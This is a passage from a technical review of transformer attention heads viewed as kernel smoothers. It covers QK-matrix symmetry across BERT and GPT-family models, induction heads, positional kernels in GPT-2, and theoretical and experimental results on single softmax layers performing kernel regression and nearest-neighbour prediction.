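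which is symmetric if $\beta_{ij}$ and $\beta_{ji}$ are equal. In next-token training, only the later token of a pair uses the earlier one as context, so one of the two terms is missing. The argument is approximate. It leaves out the softmax and assumes that each token is about as useful for predicting the other. Bidirectional models also usually hide only 15 to 30 per cent of the tokens, and Saponati and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the updates then have the symmetric form.

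The published models broadly agree with the prediction. The table gives the median over layers for some of them.

| Model | Learned to predict | Symmetry | Directionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | hidden tokens | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| BERT-base | hidden tokens | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | hidden tokens | 0.49 | −0.12 |
| ModernBERT-base | hidden tokens | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | next token | 0.15 | −0.58 |
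| LLaMA2-13B | next token | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| LLaMA3.1-405B | next token | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| Mistral-7B | next token | 0.00 | −0.58 |

Older bidirectional models differ greatly from autoregressive models in symmetry, but ModernBERT, from 2024, scores about the same as LLaMA2-13B. Directionality separates the two groups less well. BERT-tiny is bidirectional yet has one of the most negative scores, and LLaMA2-13B scores close to RoBERTa. Saponati and colleagues found a similar difference in symmetry among vision and audio models.

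Published models differ in size, data and architecture as well as training objective, so a controlled comparison is more informative. Saponati and colleagues trained models of the same design from scratch on three text collections, to predict either hidden tokens or the next token. Both scores start at zero. The hidden-token models became more symmetric, especially in their later layers, while the next-token models developed almost no symmetry and had strongly antisymmetric matrices in their middle layers. Since the architecture permits either result, the symmetry emerges from training and depends on the objective. Even bidirectional models that begin with identical query and key matrices lose some of their symmetry in training.

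These numbers are weaker evidence about individual heads, because Saponati and colleagues sum the QK matrices of all the heads in a layer and score the result. If one head attends only from A to B and another only from B to A, their sum is symmetric although neither head is. The score also ignores the signs of the eigenvalues, so a symmetric QK matrix could favor unlike tokens and fail to be positive semi-definite. For next-token models, which include nearly all current large language models, the evidence does not support the idea that training generally produces a symmetric kernel, and several of the newest models in the sample score exactly as random matrices would.

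### How an induction head compares like with like

Induction heads show why a score of zero can mislead. Elhage and colleagues found them in attention-only models with two layers. Suppose a text contains "red fox ran" and, some sentences later, the word "red" again. In the first layer, one head attends mainly to the preceding position and copies the token from that position. The vector at "fox" then contains both its own token and the preceding token, "red".

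The induction head is in the second layer. At the second "red", its query encodes "red". It forms its keys from the information the first head copied, so the key at "fox" encodes "red" and the key at "ran" encodes "fox". The query matches the key at "fox", so that position gets most of the weight. The value there carries the token "fox", and the OV matrix raises the score of "fox" as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the second head's keys depend on the first head's output. If the current token has not appeared before, the induction head attends to a special token at the start of the text and adds little to the output.

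They tested this account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which words follow which don't help there, but the heads still attended to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. A later software correction changed their published figure for the strength of composition between heads, but the random-token test does not rely on that figure. According to *Learning Source Structure* (2026), which reviews this literature, work from 2022 connects the formation of induction heads to a sharp change in in-context learning during training. The evidence is causal in small attention-only models and correlational in larger ones.

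Judged by the tokens at the two positions, an induction head is as asymmetric as a head can be. In a text that repeats A, B, C, the token A attends to B, B attends to C, and C attends to A, which is the cycle that no symmetric kernel can produce. Its QK matrix shows this too. Suppose each position's vector has one block for the current token and another for the preceding token, with a separate component for each possible token. An ideal induction head then has the QK matrix

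$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \beta I \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ sets the strength of the match. The upper right block compares the query's current token with the key's preceding token. The symmetric and antisymmetric parts of this matrix are equally large, so its symmetry score is exactly 0, the same as for random numbers.

Yet the head does compare like with like. Let $a$ be the current token at the query and $b$ the token before the key's position. The unnormalised weight is then

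$$K(a, b) = \begin{cases} e^{\beta} & \text{if } a = b, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This function of the two tokens is symmetric, and it is positive semi-definite for positive $\beta$. The asymmetry comes entirely from the step that chooses the tokens, because each position supplies its own token as a query and the previous token as a key. Wright and Gonzalez's asymmetric kernels likewise use one set of features for queries and another for keys.

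The triviality objection applies here as well. Every softmax head computes $\exp(q \cdot k / \sqrt{d})$, which is a symmetric, positive semi-definite function of the vectors $q$ and $k$, so any head contains a strict kernel if queries and keys can have separate features. The account of the induction head is a stronger claim because it specifies the two features in advance and requires them to be of the same kind. The QK matrix, combined with the first head's copying, should then match each token with itself. Elhage and colleagues checked this with the eigenvalue measure they had used for copying. Every induction head had overwhelmingly positive eigenvalues for matching in the QK circuit and for copying in the OV circuit. This result was not guaranteed, because strong K-composition alone does not make the eigenvalues positive.

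An induction head can be seen as performing a simple kernel regression. Each earlier position supplies one example, with the token at that position as the label and the token before it as the input. The head takes the current token as a new input and averages the labels of the examples whose inputs match it.

### Partial matches and pseudo-counts

The kernel of the ideal induction head matches only identical tokens. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) studied what happens when the head must match several tokens and an exact match is rare. The experiments used Markov chains of order $k$, in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last $k$ tokens. Each sequence came from a chain with newly drawn probabilities, so a model had to estimate them from the sequence itself to predict the next token.

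They first proved that a two-layer transformer can do this with a particular set of weights. In the first layer, $k$ heads copy the tokens 1, 2, ..., $k$ positions back. In the second layer, a single head compares the last $k$ tokens of the sequence with the $k$ tokens that preceded each earlier position. Every agreement at lag $r$, counting back from the position to be predicted, adds $\beta_r$ to the score. The weight on an earlier position $j$ is therefore

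$$\alpha_j \propto \exp\Bigl(\sum_{r \,\in\, \text{matches at } j} \beta_r\Bigr),$$

and the prediction is the weighted average of the tokens found at those positions.

With $k = 2$, five possible tokens a to e, and $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 2$, an earlier position that matches both tokens gets a relative weight of $e^4 \approx 54.6$, one that matches a single token gets $e^2 \approx 7.4$, and one that matches neither gets 1. Suppose one position matches both tokens and holds a. Four positions match one token, three holding b and one holding a. Another twenty match neither, and each of the five tokens appears at four of them. The model then predicts a with probability 0.63, b with 0.25 and each of the others with 0.04. As $\beta$ grows, the partial matches lose their influence and the probability of a approaches 1, based on a single example.

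When all the $\beta_r$ have the same positive value, the weight falls exponentially with the number of places where the two contexts differ. The weight is then a symmetric, positive semi-definite kernel on contexts, and $\beta$ acts as an inverse bandwidth. D'Angelo and colleagues relate the averaging to Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, a technique from older language models that mixes statistics for long and short contexts. Unlike Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, the transformer uses a mixture that depends on how many matches the sequence contains, and it also counts matches with gaps.

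Classical smoothing has a second method, which adds a small constant, or pseudo-count, to the count of every possible next token. The constructed transformer can do this with a beginning-of-sequence token, a special token that many models place at the start of every text. Its attention score is a constant $\kappa$, whatever the context, and its value is spread evenly over the vocabulary. With $|V|$ possible tokens, choosing $\kappa = k\beta + \ln(\alpha |V|)$ and letting $\beta$ grow without limit gives

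$$P(m) = \frac{N(m) + \alpha}{N + \alpha |V|},$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier positions whose context matches exactly, and $N(m)$ the number of those that hold token $m$. With $\alpha = 1$ and the single exact match from the example, a gets probability 2/6 and every other token 1/6. The beginning-of-sequence token receives five sixths of the attention. In kernel terms, it is an extra example whose label is the uniform distribution.

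To see whether training finds such weights, D'Angelo and colleagues also trained models on chains with $k = 2$ and five tokens. One was a simplified transformer without feed-forward layers that stores each head's output separately, and another was a standard two-layer transformer. In the first setting, they drew the chains' probabilities independently for each context, so a context that shares only one token with the current one gives no information about its probabilities. The optimal prediction is then the pseudo-count formula with the $\alpha$ of the drawing distribution. Without a beginning-of-sequence token, the trained models spread their attention over partial matches, which on average pulls the prediction towards uniform. With the token, they attended to exact matches and to the token itself. Models trained with and without the token both came close to the optimum.

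In the second setting, contexts that share their most recent token also tend to have similar probabilities, so partial matches are informative. The trained models used partial matches even when a beginning-of-sequence token was available, and gave more weight to a match in the most recent token than to one in the older token. The models clearly outperformed pseudo-counts with any fixed constant. The constructed model did equally well with only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ trained, which is good evidence that soft matching accounts for most of what the larger models learned. The comparison does not show that the models reached the optimum, because the best possible prediction in this setting has no simple formula. *Learning Source Structure* proposes a stricter standard for such tasks, the exact prediction that follows from the stated prior.

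The kernel in these models therefore depends on the data. D'Angelo and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the $\beta$ that imitates pseudo-counts on average in the first setting. For $k = 2$ it comes to

$$\beta \approx \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{|V|}{\sqrt{1 + \rho} - 1}\right), \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha |V|^3}{T - 3},$$

where $T$ is the length of the sequence. For five tokens and $\alpha = 1$, it gives a $\beta$ of about 2.0 at length 64 and 4.4 at length 1,000. Longer sequences contain more exact matches, so the kernel can be narrower, just as the best bandwidth in ordinary kernel regression shrinks as data accumulate.

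The attention patterns of the standard transformer agreed with the construction, and the simplified model also learned the predicted QK matrix, which aligns each query token with the corresponding earlier key token. These models were very small, with a vocabulary of five, and the experimenters set the beginning-of-sequence token's vector by hand. The experiments show that next-token training can produce a kernel with a suitable bandwidth inside an asymmetric head, but they do not establish how common such heads are in large language models.

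### Position as a second kernel

Heads also weight tokens by their position in the text. The position vector that a transformer adds to each embedding affects both the query and the key. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI with 12 layers of 12 heads, learned a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions. This design does not require position 10 to relate to position 12 in the same way that position 500 relates to position 502.

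To isolate the effect of position in a head, write the key at position $i$ as $k_i = P_i + E_i$, where $P_i$ depends only on the position and $E_i$ on the content. The exponential then splits into two factors:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot P_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \exp\!\left(\frac{q \cdot E_i}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Dividing the first factor by its sum over all visible positions gives the head's positional kernel. In the first layer, this is the attention pattern the head would produce if every position held the same token. The split is approximate because the model rescales its vectors before each layer. In later layers, averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts gives a stable estimate of $P_i$, up to a constant that the softmax cancels. The estimate assumes that the average content is the same at every position. This assumption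 becomes less reliable in deeper layers, where the model builds its own positional information, such as the number of the current sentence.

Three shapes of positional kernel appear in GPT-2 Small. Head 0.7 (layer 0, head 7, counting from zero) gives nearly all its positional weight to the last few tokens. In head 0.9, the weight falls slowly with distance, and in head 0.5 it is almost uniform. The shapes change little from one query to another. Head 0.7's pattern moves with the query, so its kernel is close to stationary, meaning it depends on the distance between two positions and hardly at all on where they are. The model's position vectors were initialized randomly, so this regularity must come from training.

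The quantity $1/\sum_i p_i^2$ measures the width of a positional kernel with weights $p_i$. A kernel that spreads its weight equally over $m$ tokens has a width of exactly $m$, and one that halves the weight with each step back has a width of about 3. In GPT-2 Small, the third and fourth layers contain many narrow kernels. Several known induction heads in the sixth layer, including 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5, have nearly uniform positional kernels, as expected, since induction heads can match tokens anywhere in the text. Width also distinguishes heads that otherwise seem alike. Heads 0.1, 0.10 and 0.5 all attend to earlier copies of the current token, but 0.1 and 0.10 give more weight to nearby copies, while 0.5 weights copies almost equally at any distance.

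When a head's attention weights depend little on content, its positional kernel alone describes much of what the head does. Six heads in the first layer of GPT-2 Small have similar, slowly decaying kernels. Their joint effect on a neuron in the feed-forward layer is roughly a sum of fixed contributions from earlier tokens, each weighted by the token's distance. Under this approximation, with the query fixed to the word "the", about 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons depend strongly on context. One of them responds positively to British spellings and negatively to American ones. The approximation treats the softmax denominator as constant, which can cause errors of up to about 25 per cent on ordinary prose for the worst of the six heads.

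Position is also a source of asymmetry. The previous-token head that feeds an induction head gives more weight to distance 1 than to distance 0. No stationary positive semi-definite kernel can describe this head, because such a kernel always has its largest value at distance 0. Elhage and colleagues explain how a head can select a fixed offset when the position vectors are sine waves. In the simplest case, position $t$ has the vector $(\cos \omega t, \sin \omega t)$, and the QK matrix is a rotation by $\theta = \omega h$, multiplied by a constant. The attention score is then highest $h$ steps back. The symmetric part of a rotation has a size proportional to $\cos\theta$ and the antisymmetric part has a size proportional to $\sin\theta$, so the symmetry score is $\cos 2\theta$. The symmetry score is 1 for a head that attends to its own position and −1 for an offset that corresponds to a quarter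 turn.

Other models build the positional kernel into the attention formula. ALiBi (attention with linear biases) subtracts $m(t - s)$ from the score that position $t$ gives to position $s$, where the slope $m$ is fixed in advance for each head. The positional kernel is then $\exp(-m(t-s))$ for every query. In the standard version with eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 to 1/256, so the widths run from about 4 tokens to about 512. T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google, instead adds a learned number to the score for each range of distances, so the dependence on distance is built in but training determines its shape.

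The positional kernels in ALiBi and T5 are stationary by design, so their stationarity is not evidence about what training produces. Training does determine the particular shape of T5's kernel, and in GPT-2 Small both the stationarity and the shape emerge from training.

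## What a single attention layer learns on synthetic tasks

Label averaging is hard to test on ordinary text because nobody knows in advance what counts as a label. Theorists therefore study prompts with explicit labels. Each token holds an input and its label, except the last, which holds a new input whose label a single attention layer must predict. The rule connecting inputs to labels changes from prompt to prompt, so the layer has to use the examples.

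Researchers have obtained four kinds of result about single attention layers. A construction gives weights that make a layer compute some rule, but training might never reach them. A theorem about minimisers identifies the weights with the lowest possible loss. A convergence proof shows that gradient descent reaches particular weights from a stated starting point. A measurement compares a trained layer with a candidate rule.

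### One gradient step written as attention

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, construct a softmax layer whose output equals one step of kernel gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Their derivation starts from a linear classifier with $C$ classes and a weight matrix $W$ with one column per class. The classifier computes scores $W^\top x$ for an input $x$ and applies a softmax to get class probabilities $p$. The label $y_i$ of example $i$ is a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The cross-entropy loss on that example is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the scores is $p - y_i$, so its gradient with respect to $W$ is $x_i (p - y_i)^\top$.

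If the classifier starts from $W = 0$, every score is zero and every class has probability $1/C$. One gradient step of size $\eta$ on the average loss over $n$ examples gives

$$W_1 = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i x_i \left(y_i - \tfrac{1}{C}\mathbf{1}\right)^\top,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The scores for a new input $x_*$ are then $W_1^\top x_*$. The term with $1/C$ subtracts the same number from every class, and the softmax ignores a shift that all classes share, so the scores reduce to

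$$s(x_*) = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i (x_i \cdot x_*)\, y_i.$$

An attention layer without a softmax can compute this sum, as it can for the linear regression example from Zhao's monograph. The labels appear unaltered only because the classifier starts from zero. A second step would use the differences between the labels and the current predictions instead.

The kernel version replaces each input $x$ by its image $\Phi(x)$ in the feature space of a kernel $K$. Since $\Phi(x_i) \cdot \Phi(x_*) = K(x_i, x_*)$, the same steps lead to

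$$s(x_*) = \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_i K(x_i, x_*)\, y_i.$$

Dragutinović and colleagues also prove this for infinite-dimensional feature spaces, where gradient descent adjusts one function per class instead of a column of weights.

The last step needs the Gaussian kernel, inputs of length one and a step size that depends on the prompt:

$$\eta(x_*) = \frac{c\, n}{\sum_j K(x_j, x_*)}.$$

With this choice, the scores become

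$$s(x_*) = c\, \frac{\sum_i K(x_i, x_*)\, y_i}{\sum_j K(x_j, x_*)} = c \sum_i \frac{\exp(x_i \cdot x_* / h^2)}{\sum_j \exp(x_j \cdot x_* / h^2)}\, y_i,$$

where $h$ is the bandwidth. The second equality holds because dot products and distances agree on unit vectors. A softmax head computes this sum if its QK matrix is a multiple of the identity on the input components and its OV matrix is $c$ times the identity on the label components. Everything else in the two matrices is zero.

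Apart from the constant $c$, this is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator applied to one-hot labels, with the adaptive step size doing the division by the total weight. One adaptive step of kernel gradient descent is therefore the same function as kernel regression followed by a softmax, so no experiment on the outputs of one layer can distinguish them. Describing the layer as gradient descent adds something only if further steps follow, which requires more layers.

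The layer's class scores average the labels exactly. The final softmax makes its probabilities differ from that average, as in the earlier "yes" and "no" example, and a larger $c$ makes the prediction more confident.

### Comparing trained layers with the formula

To see whether training finds this solution, Dragutinović and colleagues drew $C = 5$ random class vectors on the unit sphere for every prompt. Each input is another point on the sphere, and its label is the class of the nearest class vector. The prompt contains $n = 100$ labelled points, 20 from each class, but not the class vectors. The points have $d = 5$ components in the main experiment. The model is a single head with no feed-forward network, and training can change all four of its matrices.

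They compared the trained layer with the formula in two ways. For 512 prompts, they plotted the loss, the entropy of the prediction and the probability of the correct class under one against the same quantity under the other. During training, they also tracked three alignment measures, averaged over 100 prompts:

- the size of the difference between the two predictions
- the cosine similarity between their sensitivities, meaning the derivatives of the predicted probabilities with respect to the new input
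- the size of the difference between those sensitivities.

The sensitivities matter because two rules can agree on a prediction and still respond differently when the input moves.

The trained softmax layer matched the formula very closely on all of these measures, and the two gave almost equal results on individual prompts. A layer without the softmax matched one ordinary gradient step similarly well. Dragutinović and colleagues chose $h$ and $c$ by searching for the values with the lowest loss on 10,000 prompts, without fitting them to the trained layer, which makes the agreement more convincing. The QK and OV matrices together have 200 entries in this setting, but training arrived at a rule with two parameters.

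With $d = 3$, both trained weight matrices also looked like the constructed ones, and Dragutinović and colleagues could read the parameters off them. The values were $c = 7.15$ and a bandwidth that works out at about 0.30. The formula with these values closely reproduced the trained layer, while $c = 5$ and a bandwidth of about 0.34 gave visibly larger differences. Of the four claims, the architecture guaranteed only the smoother form. The symmetric kernel, the distance-based weighting and the reading of labels emerged from training.

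However, the task makes this outcome easier to reach. Inputs and labels occupy separate components of the same token, the new input and the examples come from the same distribution, and no direction in space is special. A next-token model has none of these advantages, which may partly explain why Saponati and colleagues found so little symmetry in such models.

Even on this task, the kernel solution can disappear during training. Dragutinović and colleagues added a feed-forward network after the attention layer and drew the training prompts from only $m$ fixed sets of class vectors, with $d = 3$ and 30 examples per prompt. A model can then memorise the sets instead of using the examples. With $m = 2$, it appeared to memorise at once. With 4, 8 or 16 sets, it first learned to classify from the prompt, then gradually lost this ability on new sets. With 512 or 2,048 sets, the ability lasted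 much longer. In the run with 16 sets, the weights resembled the construction when in-context accuracy was highest, but not at the end of training.

### Separating the width from the step size

A layer without a softmax has only one effective parameter, the step size. A softmax layer also has a kernel width, and its step size varies with the prompt. Dragutinović and colleagues separated these two advantages by comparing four models as the number of examples grew. Three were trained layers, and the fourth was kernel gradient descent with a width and a constant step size chosen by search.

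| Model | Width suited to the task | Step size adapts to the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer without softmax | no | no | Clearly worse than the full softmax layer |
| Softmax layer with $h$ fixed at 1 | no | yes | Little benefit from the adaptive step |
| Kernel gradient descent, constant step | yes | no | Nearly the same accuracy as the full softmax layer, but higher loss |
| Softmax layer, fully trained | yes | yes | Lowest loss |

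The width therefore accounts for most of the accuracy. With $h = 1$, an example 60 degrees from the new input gets 61 per cent of the weight of an identical one, compared with less than half a per cent at the learned width of 0.30. The difference matters when a class occupies a small region of the sphere, because with a wide kernel many moderately close points from other classes can outweigh the few nearest ones.

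The adaptive step affects confidence. With a bandwidth of 0.3, an example at distance 0.3 from the new input has a kernel value of 0.61. Suppose one prompt has a single nearby example at that distance, from class A, and another has ten, six from class A and four from class B. With a constant step size, A's lead over B is proportional to 0.61 in the first prompt and 1.21 in the second, so the model is more confident where the labels conflict. Dividing by the total weight reverses this, making the leads proportional to 1 and 0.2. Dragutinović and colleagues confirmed the effect for $d = 2$ by placing the new input in the densest or the sparsest part of 3,996 uneven prompts. No single constant step size was best in both cases.

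The learned kernel width depends on the dimension $d$. With $d = 2$, the layer attends only to points very close to the new input. In higher dimensions, fewer points lie nearby and most are nearly at right angles to the input, so the trained layers learned a wider kernel and a larger $c$. With $d = 10$, the parameters had not settled after about six million training steps, although the loss curve looked flat. The search put the best $c$ near 8,000.

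A short calculation suggests why training struggles there. When $h$ is large, $\exp(x_i \cdot x_* / h^2)$ is close to $1 + x_i \cdot x_* / h^2$. Since every class has the same number of examples, the scores become

$$s(x_*) \approx \text{constant} + \frac{c}{n h^2} \sum_i (x_i \cdot x_*)\, y_i,$$

with the same constant for every class. This is ordinary gradient descent with step size $c/h^2$. Doubling both $c$ and $h^2$ hardly changes the predictions, so the loss gives training little information about either one separately. For a wide kernel, then, a bandwidth read off the weights means less than it does for a narrow one.

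### Layers that attend to the most distant examples

Some trained layers learned a different rule, giving the highest weights to the examples furthest from the new input and subtracting the labels of those examples from the class scores. Dragutinović and colleagues call this rule "elimination" and the more usual one "selection". They trained layers from 20 random starting points in each of several settings. Most runs produced selection, but elimination appeared more often when there were few classes.

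In the idealised form of elimination, both matrices change sign:

$$s(x_*) = -c \sum_i \frac{\exp(-x_i \cdot x_* / h^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-x_j \cdot x_* / h^2)}\, y_i.$$

The attention weights are necessarily positive and sum to one, so the layer still has the form of a smoother. The QK matrix is symmetric, but its eigenvalues on the input components are negative, so the kernel is not positive semi-definite. The weight on an example increases with its distance from the query. The output is also not an average of the labels, because more weight on examples of a class lowers the predicted probability of that class.

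The geometry of the task explains why this can work. With two classes, the boundary is a plane through the centre of the sphere, so opposite points always have opposite labels. Ruling out the label of the furthest examples is then exactly as good as choosing the label of the nearest ones. With five classes, ruling out the class on the far side of the sphere still leaves four possibilities, so choosing the label of the nearest examples works better.

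The wide-kernel approximation also suggests why training can produce either selection or elimination. If both signs are negative, they cancel in the product, and elimination reduces to the same gradient step as selection. Training began from very small weights, where the kernel is extremely wide and the two rules are nearly the same. Small differences in the initial weights could therefore determine which rule a layer develops. Dragutinović and colleagues leave the question open.

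Elimination shows that a layer can solve a task designed around distance, using a smoother and a symmetric QK matrix, and still weight examples in the opposite way to kernel regression. The sign of the QK matrix reveals this difference, which accuracy alone would not.

### The width that minimises the loss

*In-Context Learning with Transformers* (Collins, Parulekar and colleagues, 2024) explains why a layer learns one width rather than another in regression, where labels are numbers and the model's loss is its squared error. In each prompt, a new function $f$ produces the labels, and random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ is added to them. The functions share a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how fast they can change, so $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$.

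Collins and colleagues fix the value matrix so that it passes on the labels, so label averaging is built in and only the QK matrix remains to be determined. For inputs distributed uniformly over the unit sphere and function classes unchanged by rotation, they prove that any QK matrix with the lowest loss is a multiple $\beta$ of the identity, with $\beta \geq 0$. Any other matrix would centre the attention away from the new input, which makes the prediction worse. The kernel's symmetry therefore follows from the task's symmetry, and choosing the best layer reduces to choosing the bandwidth $h = 1/\sqrt{\beta}$.

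The best bandwidth balances two errors. In a simplified version of the argument, the layer averages all labels within a distance $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ of the new input. The function can change by about $L/\sqrt{\beta}$ over that distance, so the squared error from using neighbours is about $L^2/\beta$. About $n \beta^{-d/2}$ examples fall inside the window, so averaging leaves a noise error of about $\sigma^2 \beta^{d/2}/n$. The sum of the two errors is smallest when

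$$\beta \propto \left(\frac{n L^2}{\sigma^2}\right)^{2/(d+2)}.$$

The best kernel is narrower when the function changes faster or there are more examples, and wider when there is more noise. With $d = 5$, doubling $L$ raises $\beta$ by about half and narrows the bandwidth by about 18 per cent. The theorem for the actual softmax is looser, placing the best $\beta$ between constant multiples of $(nL^2/\sigma^2)^{1/(d+2)}$ and $(nL^2/\sigma^2)^{2/(d+2)}$ for functions with one slope on each side of a plane.

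This theorem describes the weights with the lowest loss, but not whether gradient descent finds them. Collins and colleagues also trained layers with $d = 5$ for 2,000 steps, repeating the experiment ten times. The QK matrix grew larger when the functions changed faster, and it grew more slowly with more noise and more quickly with more examples. All three trends agree with the theorem, but they concern only the size of the matrix during a short training run, and the experiment did not test the exponents.

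Layers trained on linear functions, on functions with two slopes and on cosines did about equally well on one another's tasks, as long as all had $L = 1$. Layers trained on cosines with $L = 0.1$ or $L = 10$ did much worse on cosines with $L = 1$ than a layer trained on linear functions with $L = 1$. The layers learned how quickly labels tend to change with distance, not the form of the functions.

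The layer needs the softmax to give nearby examples a larger share of the weight. Without it, multiplying the QK matrix by a constant multiplies all the weights by the same constant, so their shares don't change. Collins and colleagues prove that the loss of a layer without softmax stays at least of order $L^2$ on the functions with two slopes, however it is trained.

They also study linear functions that depend on only a few directions in the input space. The best QK matrix then projects the inputs onto those directions, so only distance along them affects the attention weights. This result is narrower, since it considers only symmetric matrices of limited size and assumes either noise-free labels or prompts with two examples. It is a reason to be careful about testing for distance-based weighting with distances between raw inputs, because a layer that weights perfectly by distance along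 the relevant directions could look irregular when the other directions are included.

### Attention scores against a Gaussian kernel

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds*, study inputs that lie on a manifold, a smooth curved surface inside a higher-dimensional space. They construct a transformer that computes the Nadaraya-Watson estimator with a Gaussian kernel exactly. Its early layers compute the squared distance between the new input and each example, and store its negative next to the example's label. The last layer uses a softmax to turn these numbers into weights, then takes the weighted average of the labels. The inputs need not have length one, since the network calculates the distances itself.

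The construction needs a large network, with five layers of $nD$ heads each, where $D$ is the number of components in an input. For 32 examples with three components, that makes 96 heads per layer. Shen and colleagues trained a network with five layers but only one head per layer, so it cannot be a copy of the construction. It used a softmax in the last layer and ReLU in the attention of the earlier ones.

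The network was trained on 50,000 functions defined on an ordinary sphere, each a random combination of ten smooth wave patterns. The attention scores of its last layer were compared with the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\lVert x_* - x_i \rVert^2)$ on 5,000 test prompts.

| Examples in the prompt | Average correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
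| 32 | 0.67 | 0.19 |

The match here is a good deal weaker than in the classification experiments, although Shen and colleagues interpret these numbers as a strong link between attention and kernel regression. A correlation of 0.67 leaves more than half of the variation in the scores unexplained, and with 4 or 8 examples, about 8 per cent of the prompts did not give a positive correlation. The correlation also falls as the number of examples grows.

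The fixed kernel may cause part of that decline. Collins and colleagues' analysis implies that the best kernel becomes narrower as examples accumulate, but the comparison kernel has the same width for every prompt length. Fitting the width separately for each length would show whether the comparison Gaussian has the wrong width or the learned kernel is not Gaussian. The correlation also covers only the attention weights. After four earlier layers, the values in the last layer could contain something other than the labels, so the correlation does not establish that the layer averages labels.

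Shen and colleagues also plotted the scores of one head in GPT-2's last layer for five sentences, sorted from highest to lowest, and found a kernel-like shape. Any list sorted this way falls from left to right, so the plot is weak evidence that the scores depend on distance.

The main theorem bounds prediction error when the labels follow functions satisfying $|f(x) - f(x')| \leq L \cdot \text{distance}^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, on a manifold of dimension $d$. With enough training tasks, the squared error of the best-fitting transformer in the class studied falls with the number of examples $n$ at a rate of about $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha + d)}$. Up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better on such functions in general. The rate depends on the dimension of the manifold, which can be much smaller than the ambient dimension $D$. The proof relies on the best-fitting network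 doing at least as well on the training tasks as the constructed kernel regressor. It does not show that the best-fitting network is itself a kernel regressor or that gradient descent finds it.

### Where gradient descent provably arrives

Proofs about the training process itself exist for a simpler rule, which copies the label of the nearest example. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *One-Layer Transformer Provably Learns One-Nearest Neighbor In Context*, place the inputs at random on the unit sphere and give them labels of $+1$ or $-1$ that need not depend on position. Neighbouring examples then contain no information about each other's labels, so averaging does not help and the ideal kernel has a bandwidth of zero.

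A single softmax layer can approximate this rule as closely as desired by letting the QK matrix grow as a multiple of the identity. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent does this and that the loss converges to zero, even though the loss surface is not convex, so gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to reach the minimum. The proof relies on starting the QK matrix at zero except for one entry. Because the task is symmetric, training then depends on only two numbers. One multiplies the dot product between inputs and sets the bandwidth, and the other controls how much the last token attends to itself. The last token's empty label counts as zero, so attending to itself would pull the prediction towards zero. Li and colleagues prevent this by starting the nonzero entry at a large negative value.

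The trained layer also handles inputs from other distributions on the sphere. It behaves like the nearest-neighbour rule whenever the nearest example is closer than every example with a different label by a sufficient margin, and the required margin shrinks as training continues. The convergence proof covers only a restricted layer whose value matrix is fixed, so the layer never has to learn to read labels. The proof also assumes infinitely many training prompts, and Li and colleagues leave random starting weights to future work.

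The same approach fails for a rule that takes a majority vote among the $K$ nearest examples. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (Wu and Cao, 2026) proves that no single softmax layer with fixed weights computes this vote correctly for every prompt when $K$ is odd, at least 3, and at most two less than the number of examples. This holds even if the distances to the examples clearly differ.

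The difficulty arises because the weights decline smoothly with distance. Suppose the three nearest examples are at distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, with labels $+1$, $-1$ and $-1$, so their vote is $-1$. With a bandwidth of 0.3, their kernel values are 0.95, 0.25 and 0.14, so the nearest example outweighs the other two and the prediction is $+1$. With a bandwidth of 1, the other two values rise to 0.88 and 0.84, and together they outweigh the nearest. But ten more positive examples at distances near 1.5 would then contribute about 0.32 each and reverse the result again, although only the three nearest should count. Every bandwidth gives the wrong answer for some arrangement of examples.

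Wu and Cao show that the same layer can succeed if it runs several times and writes intermediate results into the sequence. This is a simplified form of chain-of-thought, in which a language model generates reasoning steps before its answer. At each step the layer selects the nearest example it has not yet used, and adds that example's label and a code for its position to a new token. The layer uses the code to skip that example in later steps. After $K - 1$ intermediate steps and a final step, the accumulated labels give the majority vote. Wu and Cao prove that gradient descent can find weights that do this, again in a stylised training set-up. Each pass still uses a softmax over distances, but the final answer counts the $K$ nearest examples equally and ignores the others, which no single pass can do for every prompt.

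## Kernel regression spread over many layers

Wu and Cao's majority vote needed several passes through one layer. A deep transformer has many different layers, and each can correct the previous layer's result, so the transformer can compute estimators that no single softmax average can produce. One of these is kernel ridge regression, which uses a strict kernel throughout but does not average labels.

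### Why kernel ridge regression can go negative

Kernel ridge regression looks for a function $f$ that fits the labels without becoming too irregular. It minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert f \rVert$ is the length of $f$ in the kernel's feature space and the ridge $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large one. The best function always has the form $f(x) = \sum_i w_i K(x_i, x)$, and its coefficients solve the linear system

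$$(K + \lambda I)\, w = y.$$

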